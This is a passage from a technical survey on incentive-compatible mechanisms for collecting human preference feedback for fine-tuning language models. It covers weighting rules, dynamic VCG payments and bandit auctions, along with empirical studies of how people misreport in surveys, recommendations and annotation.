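The lottery is slow to single out the most accurate annotator. Suppose one of five annotators has a mean squared error of 0.05 and the others 0.25. After 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's update gives the best annotator about 98% of the weight, but the lottery picks that person only about 40% of the time. This is because each annotator is considered for a point on only a fifth of the questions, and even an inaccurate annotator wins it more than half the time. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that every exactly truthful method must have regret of at least order $\sqrt{TN}$, but they haven't proved it.

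If the provider can ask only one annotator per round, the bound rises to order $T^{2/3}N^{1/3}\log T$. Asking a second annotator, chosen at random, brings it back down to order $\sqrt{TN}\log T$.

Freeman and colleagues tested their own lottery on the football forecasts, where it did worse than the Weighted-Score Update, especially in larger groups. They expected the Weighted-Score Update to work better in practice even with annotators who look ahead, because those annotators gain so little by lying. That seems right for a contract of a few weeks, because a provider using the lottery would learn almost nothing in that time.

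### When today's outcome predicts later accuracy

The two guarantees for the whole horizon assume that annotators see no connection between rounds. Hao and Duan's update needs a similar assumption. To see why, let $V_1$ be the total weight an annotator expects over all later rounds, per unit of weight after this one, if the first answer turns out right. Let $V_0$ be the same quantity if it turns out wrong. An annotator who believes $p$ and reports $q$ expects a total proportional to

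$$p\,V_1\big[1-\alpha(1-q)^2\big]+(1-p)\,V_0\big[1-\alpha q^2\big]$$

This is highest at

$$q^*=\frac{p\,V_1}{p\,V_1+(1-p)\,V_0}$$

If the annotator is uncertain of the outcome, their best report is honest only when $V_1 = V_0$. When the two values differ, the best report leans towards the outcome after which weight is worth more.

Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that the expert who checks the answers will prefer a long answer to a short one. If the expert prefers the long answer, the annotator has understood the expert's taste and can expect a mean squared error of 0.05 from then on. If the expert prefers the short one, the annotator will have to report 0.5 every time, with an error of 0.25. In a 20-round contract with $\alpha = 0.27$, $V_1$ is 16.9 and $V_0$ is 10.9, so the annotator does best by reporting 0.70 instead of the 0.60 they believe.

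A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the distortion from shares, but it does not solve the problem here if the contract is longer. Over 500 rounds with $\alpha = 0.053$, $V_1$ is 277 and $V_0$ is 75, and the best report rises to 0.85. Each round changes the weights less, but the difference in accuracy builds up over many more rounds.

Connections like this are likely whenever the same expert checks the answers every week. Asking more questions per round doesn't help if the expert's taste affects all of them. The provider could weaken the connection by publishing clear standards beforehand or changing the experts.

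Rivals' accuracy can matter too when annotators compete to be followed. Komiyama and colleagues describe a case in which a rival who does badly in the first round will do badly in every later one, while a rival who does well will be too good to beat. Suppose the rival reports a probability of 1 and Anna believes it is 0.6. Anna has a chance of being followed only if the rival is wrong, so she should report 0, as if she were certain of the rival's error.

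### Building a reputation and spending it

Kleine Buening and colleagues raise a more basic objection to Hao and Duan's model. They argue that real annotators care about how the fine-tuned model turns out, not about the weight given to their reports. Such annotators would value that weight mainly because it makes a later false report more effective.

Suppose Dana, one of five annotators, works for a company that sells headphones. The contract runs for 20 rounds with one question each, and $\alpha$ is 0.27. Dana answers honestly for 19 rounds with a mean squared error of 0.05, while the others average 0.25, so her share of the weight grows from 20% to 42%.

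The last question is whether the model should recommend her company's headphones over a rival's. All five annotators, including Dana, think the probability that this is the better answer is 0.2. The results depend on what she reports:

| Dana's share | Dana's report | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.2 (honest) | 0.20 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.36 |
| 42% | 1 | 0.54 |

Dana can push the average above 0.5 only because of her reputation. If the starting model recommends each pair equally often and the penalty strength $\tau$ is 0.1, the tuned model will recommend her company's headphones more than four times as often as the rival's. She gave up nothing to build her reputation, because honest answers were also the best way to increase her weight, and she loses nothing by lying now, because no round follows.

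An annotator can also gain by lying earlier in the contract. If the expert finds that Dana was wrong, her share falls only to 35%. Two more rounds of honest work would bring it back above 37.5%, the share she needs to push the average past 0.5 again. The loss would be even smaller with 20 questions per round. The update uses the average error over all the questions, so one false report would cut her expected weight by less than 1%.

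More generally, let $s$ be an annotator's share, $v$ the value to them of moving the average from 0 to 1, and $F$ the value of keeping their present weight for the remaining rounds. With one question per round, reporting $q$ instead of the honest $p$ gains them $vs(q-p)$ and costs them $\alpha F(q-p)^2$ on average. The best distortion, as far as the scale allows, is

$$q-p=\frac{v\,s}{2\alpha F}$$

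The best lie is never zero for an annotator who has any weight and wants to move the average. A small lie gains influence in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows only with the square. If $F$ is five times $v$, Dana's best report is 0.36 instead of 0.2. As the end of the contract approaches, $F$ shrinks and the best lie grows. Reducing $\alpha$ would make Anna hedge less, but it would also reduce the penalty for each of Dana's lies.

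### Limiting what a reputation can buy

The results on self-interested experts don't cover Dana, because those experts want their advice followed but have no stake in the answer. In the last round, she is in the same position as an annotator who is asked only once, so the impossibility result for truthful rules without payments applies to her. A provider can still reduce the effect of her lying.

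**Capping weights.** If no annotator's share may exceed 30%, Dana can raise the average only to 0.44. But the cap also protects her from punishment, because her uncapped share is still 35% after the expert exposes the lie, and the cap reduces it to the same 30% as before. The cap also prevents the provider from relying fully on a very good annotator. If one annotator is always right and the others always report 0.5, a 30% cap leaves the average off by 0.35 in every round, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

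A weighted median would be more effective against Dana. The others hold 58% of the weight and all report 0.2, so the median stays at 0.2 whatever she reports. This protection disappears once she has more than half the weight. The regret bound for the weighted average also doesn't apply to a median.

The provider could put sensitive questions to new annotators and weight their answers equally, so that nobody could use a reputation built in earlier rounds to sway the result. This has the same drawbacks as hiring new annotators every round, and the provider would also have to recognise the sensitive questions in advance.

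The provider could wait for the expert's verdict and update the weights before training on that round's reports. With one question per round, Dana's share would fall to 35% before training, and the average would be 0.48. With 20 questions, her share would hardly change, and the average would still be about 0.53. To stop her, the provider would have to check that particular question, and then it could train on the expert's verdict instead of the annotators' reports. A longer delay might discourage annotators who want quick results, but a company that expects to sell headphones for years can wait.

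## Setting payments while still learning preferences

A provider could charge Dana's company for her influence instead of trying to limit it. An ordinary VCG payment would usually be the wrong amount, because it covers only what the other annotators lose in the current round, while a report can also change the models they get later. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) gives a charge that covers both, but the provider has to know a great deal in advance to calculate it. Later mechanisms are designed to learn some of this information from people's reports.

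### Charging for effects on later rounds

In the dynamic pivot mechanism, every group reports its current preferences in every round. The provider finds the plan for this round and all later ones that gives the highest total welfare, then does the same with each group left out. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\big[v_j(a^{-i}) - v_j(a)\big] + \delta\,\big[W_{-i}(a^{-i}) - W_{-i}(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the provider's choice for this round, and $a^{-i}$ is the choice it would make without group $i$. $W_{-i}(a)$ is the welfare the other groups can expect from the next round on if the provider chooses $a$ now and ignores group $i$ afterwards. The discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, makes later rounds count for less.

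Suppose three hospitals each want their own version of a model, and the provider can train one version a month. The versions are worth 10, 8 and 5 to them, and each month of waiting reduces the value by 10%. If hospital 1 goes first, the others lose 8 this month, because hospital 2 would otherwise have gone first. But from next month on they get 12.5 instead of 5, since both of their versions are still to come. That gain of 7.5 is worth 6.75 today, so hospital 1 pays the others' net loss of 1.25.

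A provider that held a separate second-price auction every month would charge hospital 1 the full 8. Hospital 1 could then bid low and wait. Its gain after payment, in today's value, would be:

| Month in which hospital 1 wins | Separate auctions | Dynamic pivot mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 2.00 | 8.75 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 8.55 |
| 3 | 8.10 | 8.10 |

Hospital 1 does best in the separate auctions by understating its value until nobody else is left, but under the dynamic charge its best strategy is to report its true value.

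Bergemann and Välimäki prove that reporting honestly is each group's best choice after any history and whatever the other groups currently want, provided those groups are honest too. A group may still learn something later that makes it wish it had reported differently. No honest group is ever better off leaving, and the provider never has to pay anyone.

The mechanism also avoids the ratchet effect without long-term promises. A provider that wants to maximise total welfare, unlike one that wants to maximise revenue, has no reason to change its plan once it knows what a group values, so it needs to commit only to the current round's charge.

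The charge is hard to calculate because the provider must know from the start how likely each group's preferences are to change, and in what way, after every choice it could make. For example, it would have to predict how each hospital's preferences would respond to every version of the model. Each group's preferences must also change independently of the others', which would not be the case if a new treatment altered what all the hospitals wanted.

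In *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025), the seller learns these probabilities during the auctions. It keeps each new plan for longer than the last, and always makes some choices at random to learn about plans that it never carries out but needs for calculating the payments. In the long run, the mechanism is approximately truthful, individually rational and efficient with high probability. But the proof assumes that the market can move from any state to any other in a single round, whatever the seller does. A model in training can't do that, because each update starts from the previous version.

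### Learning costs from comparisons

Bidders in these auctions have to put a number on every outcome. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, which Leo Landolt and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference AISTATS in 2026, needs only comparisons. Its main example is a local electricity market, where a grid operator pays households to adjust their heating or cooling and wants to keep their total discomfort low. The one-shot version has four steps:

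1. The operator chooses $K$ pairs of plans to ask each household about. It assumes that a household's cost is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of a plan, and picks the pairs that reveal most about the weights. This method, D-optimal design, needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs, which the operator can repeat, however many plans are possible.
2. Each household reports which plan in each pair it prefers.
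3. The operator fits a Bradley-Terry model to each household's own answers to estimate its weights.
4. The operator carries out the plan with the lowest total estimated cost and pays each household whatever its participation saves the others.

Suppose three households must cut their use by 6 kWh in total, and cutting $x$ kWh costs each of them $0.2x^2$ dollars in discomfort. The best plan has each cut 2 kWh, at a cost of $0.80 each. Without household 1, the other two would have to cut 3 kWh each, and their combined cost would rise from $1.60 to $3.60. Household 1 therefore receives the $2.00 difference and gains $1.20 after its own discomfort.

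If household 1 answers as if its costs were twice as high, it has to cut only 1.2 kWh, but its payment falls to about $1.30 and its gain falls to $1.01. Under a pay-as-bid rule, which pays each household its own estimated cost, the household would gain nothing if it answered truthfully and $0.29 if it exaggerated its costs in the same way.

The payment formula in the paper contains a slip. Its calculation of what the others would lose without household 1 still allows plans that give household 1 all the work, so no household would ever receive a positive payment. The proof of individual rationality requires leaving the household out altogether, as the example does. The proof of truthfulness holds for both versions of the formula.

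Because the operator only estimates costs, the mechanism is approximately truthful. With high probability, whatever the others answer, no household can gain more by lying than an amount of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $K$ is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit, which is enough to offset a doubling of the features. The limit also depends on a constant omitted here, which includes a factor of about 12 if the costs of two plans can differ by 5 units.

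In the Bradley-Terry model, a household that chooses very consistently looks just like one with high costs. Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator knows how consistent each household is. If the operator doesn't know this, they suggest offering the same plan with two different payments and seeing how often the household picks the lower payment. Few people would ever pick it, so this test may not reveal much about how consistently they choose between plans.

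### Separating learning from payment

In the many-round version, the operator alternates between exploration, when it asks for comparisons, and exploitation, when it uses what it has learned to choose plans and VCG payments.

Every household receives a fixed sum for each pair of plans in an exploration phase, equal to twice the highest possible cost of a plan. This covers the cost of both plans, so an honest household can't lose money during exploration. Neither the sum nor the choice of pairs depends on anyone's answers, so a household can't get a better payment or more convenient questions by lying. Lying can only affect the exploitation phases, where VCG payments limit what a household can gain from it.

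Stage $s$ consists of $K$ exploration rounds and about $\tfrac{5}{6}K\sqrt{s}$ exploitation rounds. With $K = 12$, there are 10 exploitation rounds in the first stage, 20 in the fourth and 100 in the hundredth. If every stage had only 10 exploitation rounds, the operator would spend more than half of all rounds exploring, even after it had learned nearly everything it needed. If the number of exploitation rounds grew much faster, it would rely on poor estimates for too long.

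Under this schedule, the operator collects on the order of $T^{2/3}$ comparisons in $T$ rounds. The error in its estimates shrinks with the square root of that number, so it is of order $T^{-1/3}$. A household's possible gain from lying is therefore also of order $T^{-1/3}$ per round, which adds up to $T^{2/3}$ over all rounds. Ignoring constants, the number of features and logarithmic factors, this gives:

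| Rounds | Limit on total gain from lying | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Landolt and colleagues call the mechanism asymptotically truthful because the gain from lying approaches zero per round. But the limit on the total gain is a hundred times higher over a million rounds than over a thousand. A gain of 0.01 per round might not be worth the trouble if a household had to work out a new lie each time, but a household that invents false tastes once and keeps answering accordingly will care about the total.

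The proof also takes the other households' answers as given. It therefore doesn't cover households that reward or punish one another for earlier answers.

### The simulated electricity market

Landolt and colleagues tested their mechanism on simulated households, not on a language model. The households had to provide 15 kWh of flexibility in total, and their true cost weights were between 0.1 and 0.5. One household answered as if its weights were higher or lower than they really were. After 1,000 comparisons, the most it gained in any run was:

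| Change in the household's weights | Pay-as-bid | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Exaggerating costs was clearly profitable under pay-as-bid. Under VCG, the largest gains were about the size of the normal variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03). But with few comparisons, lying could still be profitable under VCG.

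The simulations included lying only in the one-shot version. The many-round test ran for 2,000 rounds, with five comparisons in each exploration phase, and every household was honest. Regret per round fell at about the rate the theory predicts, but the test did not measure how much a household could gain by lying over 2,000 rounds.

### Reporting numbers instead of comparisons

The schedule of lengthening phases comes from *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). Its participants could be cloud-computing customers who learn what a service level is worth to them by using it, then report a number. In each exploration phase, every customer tries every service level for free. This works for a short list of options, whereas the method of Landolt and colleagues can also handle infinitely many plans.

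Kandasamy and colleagues consider whether the provider should also learn from reports made during exploitation. Using all the reports lowered regret in a simulation with ten people competing for one item over 3,000 rounds, but doing so gives participants more chances to influence later choices and prices. With ten participants, the limit on the gain from lying is about 62 times higher than when the provider uses exploration reports alone. The higher limit holds only if the other participants don't change how they report over time, while the lower one holds whatever they do.

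Even the lower limit is very loose. For the simulated auction, it is about 6,600 if the noise in people's values has a standard deviation of 0.5. The item is worth at most 1 per round on average, or 3,000 in total, so the limit rules nothing out. The limit would fall below the item's maximum total value only after nearly 50,000 rounds.

Faster learning can't fully solve the problem. Kandasamy and colleagues measure how far outcomes for the participants, the provider and total welfare fall short of what VCG would achieve if everyone's values were known. The largest of these shortfalls, with the one for welfare multiplied by the number of participants, must grow at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, even if everyone is honest. To set each person's charge, the provider must learn what would be best without them, which can mean trying options it has no other reason to try.

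Earlier research on online advertising found the same rate. A website has to learn how often people click on each advertisement while advertisers bid for clicks. Without strategic bidders, a good learning algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, proved that a truthful auction's revenue regret must be of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. They called the extra factor of $T^{1/6}$ the price of truthfulness. Over a million rounds, this factor makes the regret ten times larger.

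In *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) found a similar loss of welfare in deterministic auctions and traced it to the payments. A truthful price depends on how many clicks an advertiser would have received with a different bid. The website can't observe those clicks if it showed someone else's advertisement. Under mild conditions, a truthful auction with two advertisers must therefore learn only from rounds in which the bids don't affect which advertisement it shows.

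Randomizing the auction can remove most of this loss. In *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010) designed auctions with regret close to $\sqrt{T}$ in which bidding honestly is the best strategy on average over the auction's random draws. However, each advertiser bids only once, at the start, and the website can count the clicks itself, whereas annotators report repeatedly on preferences that nobody else can observe.

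A provider can also accept a small incentive to lie in return for faster learning. Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, consider a buyer who doesn't yet know which supplier is best for each kind of job. If the buyer explores first and then stops learning, suppliers have a dominant strategy of stating their true costs, and regret is of order $T^{2/3}$. If the buyer fixes only the prices and keeps learning whom to choose, regret falls to order $\sqrt{T}$. Suppliers can then gain by lying, but under an additional condition they gain no more than order $T^{-1/4}$ per round. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000, while the limit on the gain from lying rises from zero to about 0.03 per round.

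A provider could use such an auction to hire annotators for different subjects if it could measure the quality of their work. But like a Vickrey auction, this auction would make them honest only about their price.

### From households to language models

Nobody seems to have used payments of this kind to fine-tune a language model over many rounds. Hao and Duan study fine-tuning in rounds, but they adjust annotators' weights instead.

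*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) is the closest work on training a shared model with payments. Participants compute updates to the model from their own data and can exaggerate them to pull the model towards that data. In a simple case with five participants, one who triples every update roughly halves their own long-run squared error, while the group's average error rises.

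Participants in Chen and Wang's scheme pay each other, so the budget balances. The total gain from manipulation stays finite however long training lasts, which is a much stronger guarantee than a limit that grows like $T^{2/3}$. However, participants in their model can only scale up their updates or add random noise, so they can't aim a lie at one topic, as Dana does with headphones. The experiments involved classifying images and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's works, not fine-tuning on preferences.

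Landolt and colleagues' mechanism uses the same kind of reports as RLHF, but it would be hard to apply to RLHF annotators. Households answer honestly because they will have to live with the resulting plan. Annotators who never use the model could guess throughout the exploration phase and still collect the fixed payment. The mechanism would better suit the hospitals that share a model.

Even the hospitals would have to supply many comparisons if the reward model used many features. The theory requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons from each participant in every exploration phase, which is over 500,000 for a thousand features. One person making 1,000 judgements a week would need almost ten years to finish the first phase. At that rate, a hospital with 100 people doing this work would need about five weeks.

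The mechanism also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed, but people who get used to better responses may start to expect more. The set of possible plans must also stay fixed, so that the operator can choose its questions without looking at anyone's reports. In fine-tuning, earlier reports normally influence which pairs annotators compare next, so annotators could again gain by lying to change the questions.

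The lengthening phases are also a poor fit for fine-tuning. They make new comparisons increasingly rare, while each updated model needs fresh judgements.

Finally, the payments need not match the provider's budget. In the example with three households, the operator pays $6.00 for discomfort valued at $2.40, on top of the fixed payments for exploration. Hospitals would instead pay the provider, but the provider might have to repeat the extra training runs used to calculate their charges after every exploration phase.

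## Evidence that people misreport feedback

Sun and colleagues tested their charge, and Hao and Duan their weights, without human annotators, so their tests can't show whether anyone would lie. The evidence about real people comes mostly from related areas such as paid surveys and music recommendations, and it is much stronger for some motives than for others.

### Lying to qualify for paid work

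Hao and Duan cite two studies of Mechanical Turk for their claim that workers lie to get into better-paid tasks. One of them, *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017), supports the claim fairly well. Across four studies on the platform, a substantial number of participants misstated their demographics or the products they owned in order to qualify. Some knew the requirements because the researchers had stated them. Others worked them out from being turned away or from experience with similar studies, so people can learn over repeated attempts which false answers will qualify them.

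Even a low rate of lying can fill a study with impostors if few applicants qualify. Suppose a provider wants pharmacists to judge medical answers, and 1,000 people apply, of whom 20 are pharmacists. If 5% of the others falsely claim to be pharmacists, the 49 impostors will outnumber the real pharmacists by more than two to one.

In the other study, *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 people who had taken surveys meant for the United States. At the peak in 2018, about 20% were either abroad or using a service that hides a person's location. They got round a rule about where they lived, but this doesn't show that they lied about their experience or devices.

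People who hid their location also gave worse answers. In a survey of 576 people, 24% of them failed simple quality checks, compared with 2.8% of ordinary respondents. Yet they spent an average of 135 seconds on four factual questions about politics, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary respondents, probably because they were looking up the answers. This is a concern for providers that rely on golden questions, because people may work hard on the questions that have a known answer and rush the rest.

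The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised experiment, *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues, 2019), which offered 2,275 American adults money for a one-minute survey about vaccines. Some participants qualified only if they had received a flu vaccine in the past six months, and others only if they had not. In a control group, where the answer didn't affect eligibility, 52.2% said they had received one.

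| Payment | Reported a recent vaccine when this was required | Reported a recent vaccine when this disqualified them |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| $10 | 62.8% | 41.8% |
| $20 | 62.1% | 46.7% |

The researchers estimated from these differences that between 10.5% and 22.8% of the people who didn't qualify lied about it. Raising the payment from $5 to $20 made no clear difference, and roughly four out of five people who could have earned $20 for a minute's work by lying told the truth. These results fit poorly with the theory's assumption that people lie whenever it pays.

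Annotators might be less honest than the people in the vaccination experiment. A false answer about a vaccination is clearly a lie, but someone who guesses which of two answers is better may not feel dishonest. The experiment also asked each person only once, so nobody could learn that lying worked and do it again.

### Letting a language model answer

Annotators can save effort by guessing, and now also by passing the question to a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often survey participants use language models. In July and August 2025, they asked 250 people about drones and privacy while recording their keystrokes and any copying and pasting. They suspected that 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for at least one written answer. A good record on the platform was little protection, since everyone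 in the study had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work.

When the researchers politely asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, none appeared to use it. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers disabled copying and pasting instead. Fewer people then used a language model, but the quality of the data fell. Many of these workers probably never intended to make an effort.

The figures are estimates because Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a model. They also couldn't distinguish people who had used a model to edit their answers from people who had never read the question.

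Researchers who hire crowd workers report the same problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. This counts researchers who noticed the problem, not workers who caused it, so it says little about how common the behaviour is. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of this very survey.)

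Neither study gives a rate for preference judgements. A provider would find it much harder to notice that a model had chosen "A" or "B" than that it had written an answer, because a click leaves no text that might look suspiciously fluent.

Annotators who delegate to a language model would also earn the reward under most payment schemes designed to encourage effort. Xu and Malkin note that language models pass ordinary attention checks, arguably better than people do. The models would presumably also do well on golden questions with obvious answers. If many annotators consult the same model, their reports will also agree. Under the *Carrot and Stick* payment, copying one consistent ranking would earn them as much as always choosing the longer answer. The provider would then pay human wages for an AI judge that it could have used directly.

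### Feedback meant to shape what comes next

The best evidence that people look ahead when they give feedback comes from an experiment with a music player. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 657 people used a player built for the study in two five-minute sessions. The songs were random whatever people did, but half of the participants believed their behaviour would determine some personal recommendations at the end. These participants liked or disliked 3.6 more songs per session than the others and skipped more songs within the first few seconds.

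Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated an average of 11.7 songs and the second 6.4, so people were responding to what they believed about the algorithm as well as to the music. Those who often used music services also responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations than those who rarely did, possibly because they cared more about what they would hear later.

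The experiment couldn't check whether people really liked the songs they said they liked, so the extra feedback may have been truthful. The survey afterwards is better evidence of misreporting. Nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence their recommendations in everyday life, and some ignored songs they enjoyed so that the service wouldn't give them too many similar ones. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), which is about how people give feedback to recommendation systems, describes the same habit of ignoring content they like.

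These listeners were mostly shaping their own recommendations. An annotator who steers a shared model also changes it for everyone else, and there is less evidence about people steering what others see. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 users said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. One wanted more viewers to see a woman who was raising money. Two people, though, had avoided content to keep others from learning about their interests, not to steer what others saw. The survey relied on people's memories of what they had done, and it didn't measure whether anyone else's feed changed.

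Public sites that rank language models seem an obvious target for misreporting, because any visitor can vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal calculated in 2024 that if a tenth of the votes were careless or hostile, models could move by up to five places. They simulated the bad votes, so their result shows how much such votes could change a ranking, but not how common they are.

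### The "wet bias" of weather forecasters

Hao and Duan give the wet bias as their real-world example of people misreporting to be given more weight. Their reference for it is a theoretical paper by Roughgarden and Schrijvers, not a study of forecasters.

In 2008, Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim compared 14 months of forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, with the actual weather at 42 places. The forecasts overstated the chance of rain overall, especially in the warmer months. Nate Silver made the term "wet bias" popular in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, where he reports that it rained only about 5% of the time when the channel had given a 20% chance. He attributes the bias to viewers, who blame a forecaster for unexpected rain but are happy about unexpected sunshine.

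The exaggeration may well be deliberate, but its purpose is to avoid complaints from viewers. Nobody was combining these forecasts with others and giving more weight to the more accurate ones. If somebody had been, the bias would have hurt the forecasters. A forecaster who believes 5% but says 20% adds 0.0225 to their expected squared error, which lowers their weight under Hao and Duan's update. Even under Hedge, forecasters gain weight by exaggerating only towards the nearer end of the scale, so one who believed 5% and wanted more weight would have said less than 5%.

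The example is better evidence of a different problem, which is that people skew their reports when others blame them more for one kind of mistake than for the other. An annotator who expects a complaint after approving a dangerous answer, but never after rejecting a harmless one, has the same reason to overstate risk.

There seems to be no field evidence that annotators misreport to give their judgements more weight. This isn't reassuring, because providers have mostly averaged judgements, so annotators have had no extra weight to compete for. They may start misreporting once they can gain weight by doing so.

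### Honest disagreement and mistakes

Annotators who contradict their colleagues, or who answer the same question differently on different days, may be lying, guessing or answering honestly about material that is hard to judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers labelled texts that other people had already labelled. Two randomly chosen labels were 10 percentage points more likely to differ on texts that had split the earlier annotators than on texts where they had all agreed. But the crowd workers agreed with the earlier annotators less often than language models did, so the difficulty of the texts probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

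People can also fail to notice when their choice has been switched. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people on Prolific compared pairs of AI-written answers. Four times per person, the researchers presented the rejected answer as the preferred one and asked the person to justify choosing it. For 39 of the 50, all four swaps went undetected. Some of their explanations still fitted the original choice, which suggests that a few people remembered it without realising anything was wrong. Others may have noticed and said nothing in order to finish sooner. In either case, asking annotators to confirm their choices would catch few errors.

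Other annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on political surveys going back to 1964, in which people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same question again months later. They think this is less of a problem when responses clearly differ in quality, but that annotators may invent an opinion on the spot when judging political neutrality or emotional support. Paying these annotators for honesty doesn't help much, because their only honest answer would be "no preference", which many annotation tasks don't offer.

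Honest annotators can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting, they may disagree about most answers even though each is consistent. Showing them the same pair twice won't reveal this difference in interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues say the remedy is to improve the instructions, whereas a real difference in values might call for different models for different people.

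We can't learn much about an annotator from a wrong label. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to pick out 100 suspicious judgements from a well-known Anthropic dataset. People who reviewed them considered 47 mislabelled. This isn't the dataset's error rate, because the researchers had looked for judgements that were likely to be wrong. The review also didn't show whether the original annotators were careless, biased towards long answers or just of a different opinion.

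A provider can learn more by changing the incentives while keeping the questions the same, as the vaccine and music experiments did. If annotators are careless, their judgements should become more consistent when careful work pays better. If they want to steer the model, they should exaggerate more when they know their reports count for more. Honest disagreement should stay roughly the same.

### How people behave when honesty pays

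Truthful mechanisms work only if people recognise that honesty is their best choice. In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran laboratory Vickrey auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Prices were about 11% higher than if everyone had bid what the item was worth to them. In an open auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, people soon learned to drop out when the price reached what the item was worth to them. The incentives are essentially the same in both auctions, but the right strategy is easier to see in the open one.

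People sometimes misreport their preferences even when the stakes are high. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer (2021) studied applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel, where places are allocated by a matching scheme in which applicants can't gain by misreporting. Applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. Some ranked it higher without the scholarship, although the scholarship came with no conditions and asking for it couldn't hurt their chances of getting in.

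David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2022) tested a version of the quadratic scoring rule that pays through a lottery, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy whatever people think about risk. People who received information about the incentives made more false reports, and these leaned towards the middle of the scale. If annotators did the same under Hao and Duan's update, the provider would see weaker preferences than the annotators really had. Explaining the formula in more detail might increase false reporting, so a provider may do better to tell annotators only that honest reports earn the most.

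Small misreports are also hard to unlearn. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 costs an annotator an average of one cent per dollar at stake. Luck on a single question can change the payment by far more, so the annotator could make the same mistake for weeks without noticing.

Tests of the Bayesian truth serum have had mixed results, partly because participants were sceptical or unsure about the reward.

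Nobody seems to have observed how real annotators respond to a truthful mechanism while a provider collects their preferences for fine-tuning. The test of golden questions on Prolific came close, but it didn't vary how much participants would earn by answering honestly. The *Trick or Treat* players faced payments designed to reward honesty, but they reported facts rather than preferences.

A provider could run the missing experiment during an ordinary contract by randomly assigning annotators to different payment rules and giving them the same pairs to judge. The experiment would need to run for many rounds, because the profitable false claim in *Trick or Treat* became common only gradually. A single week of honest reports would therefore prove very little.
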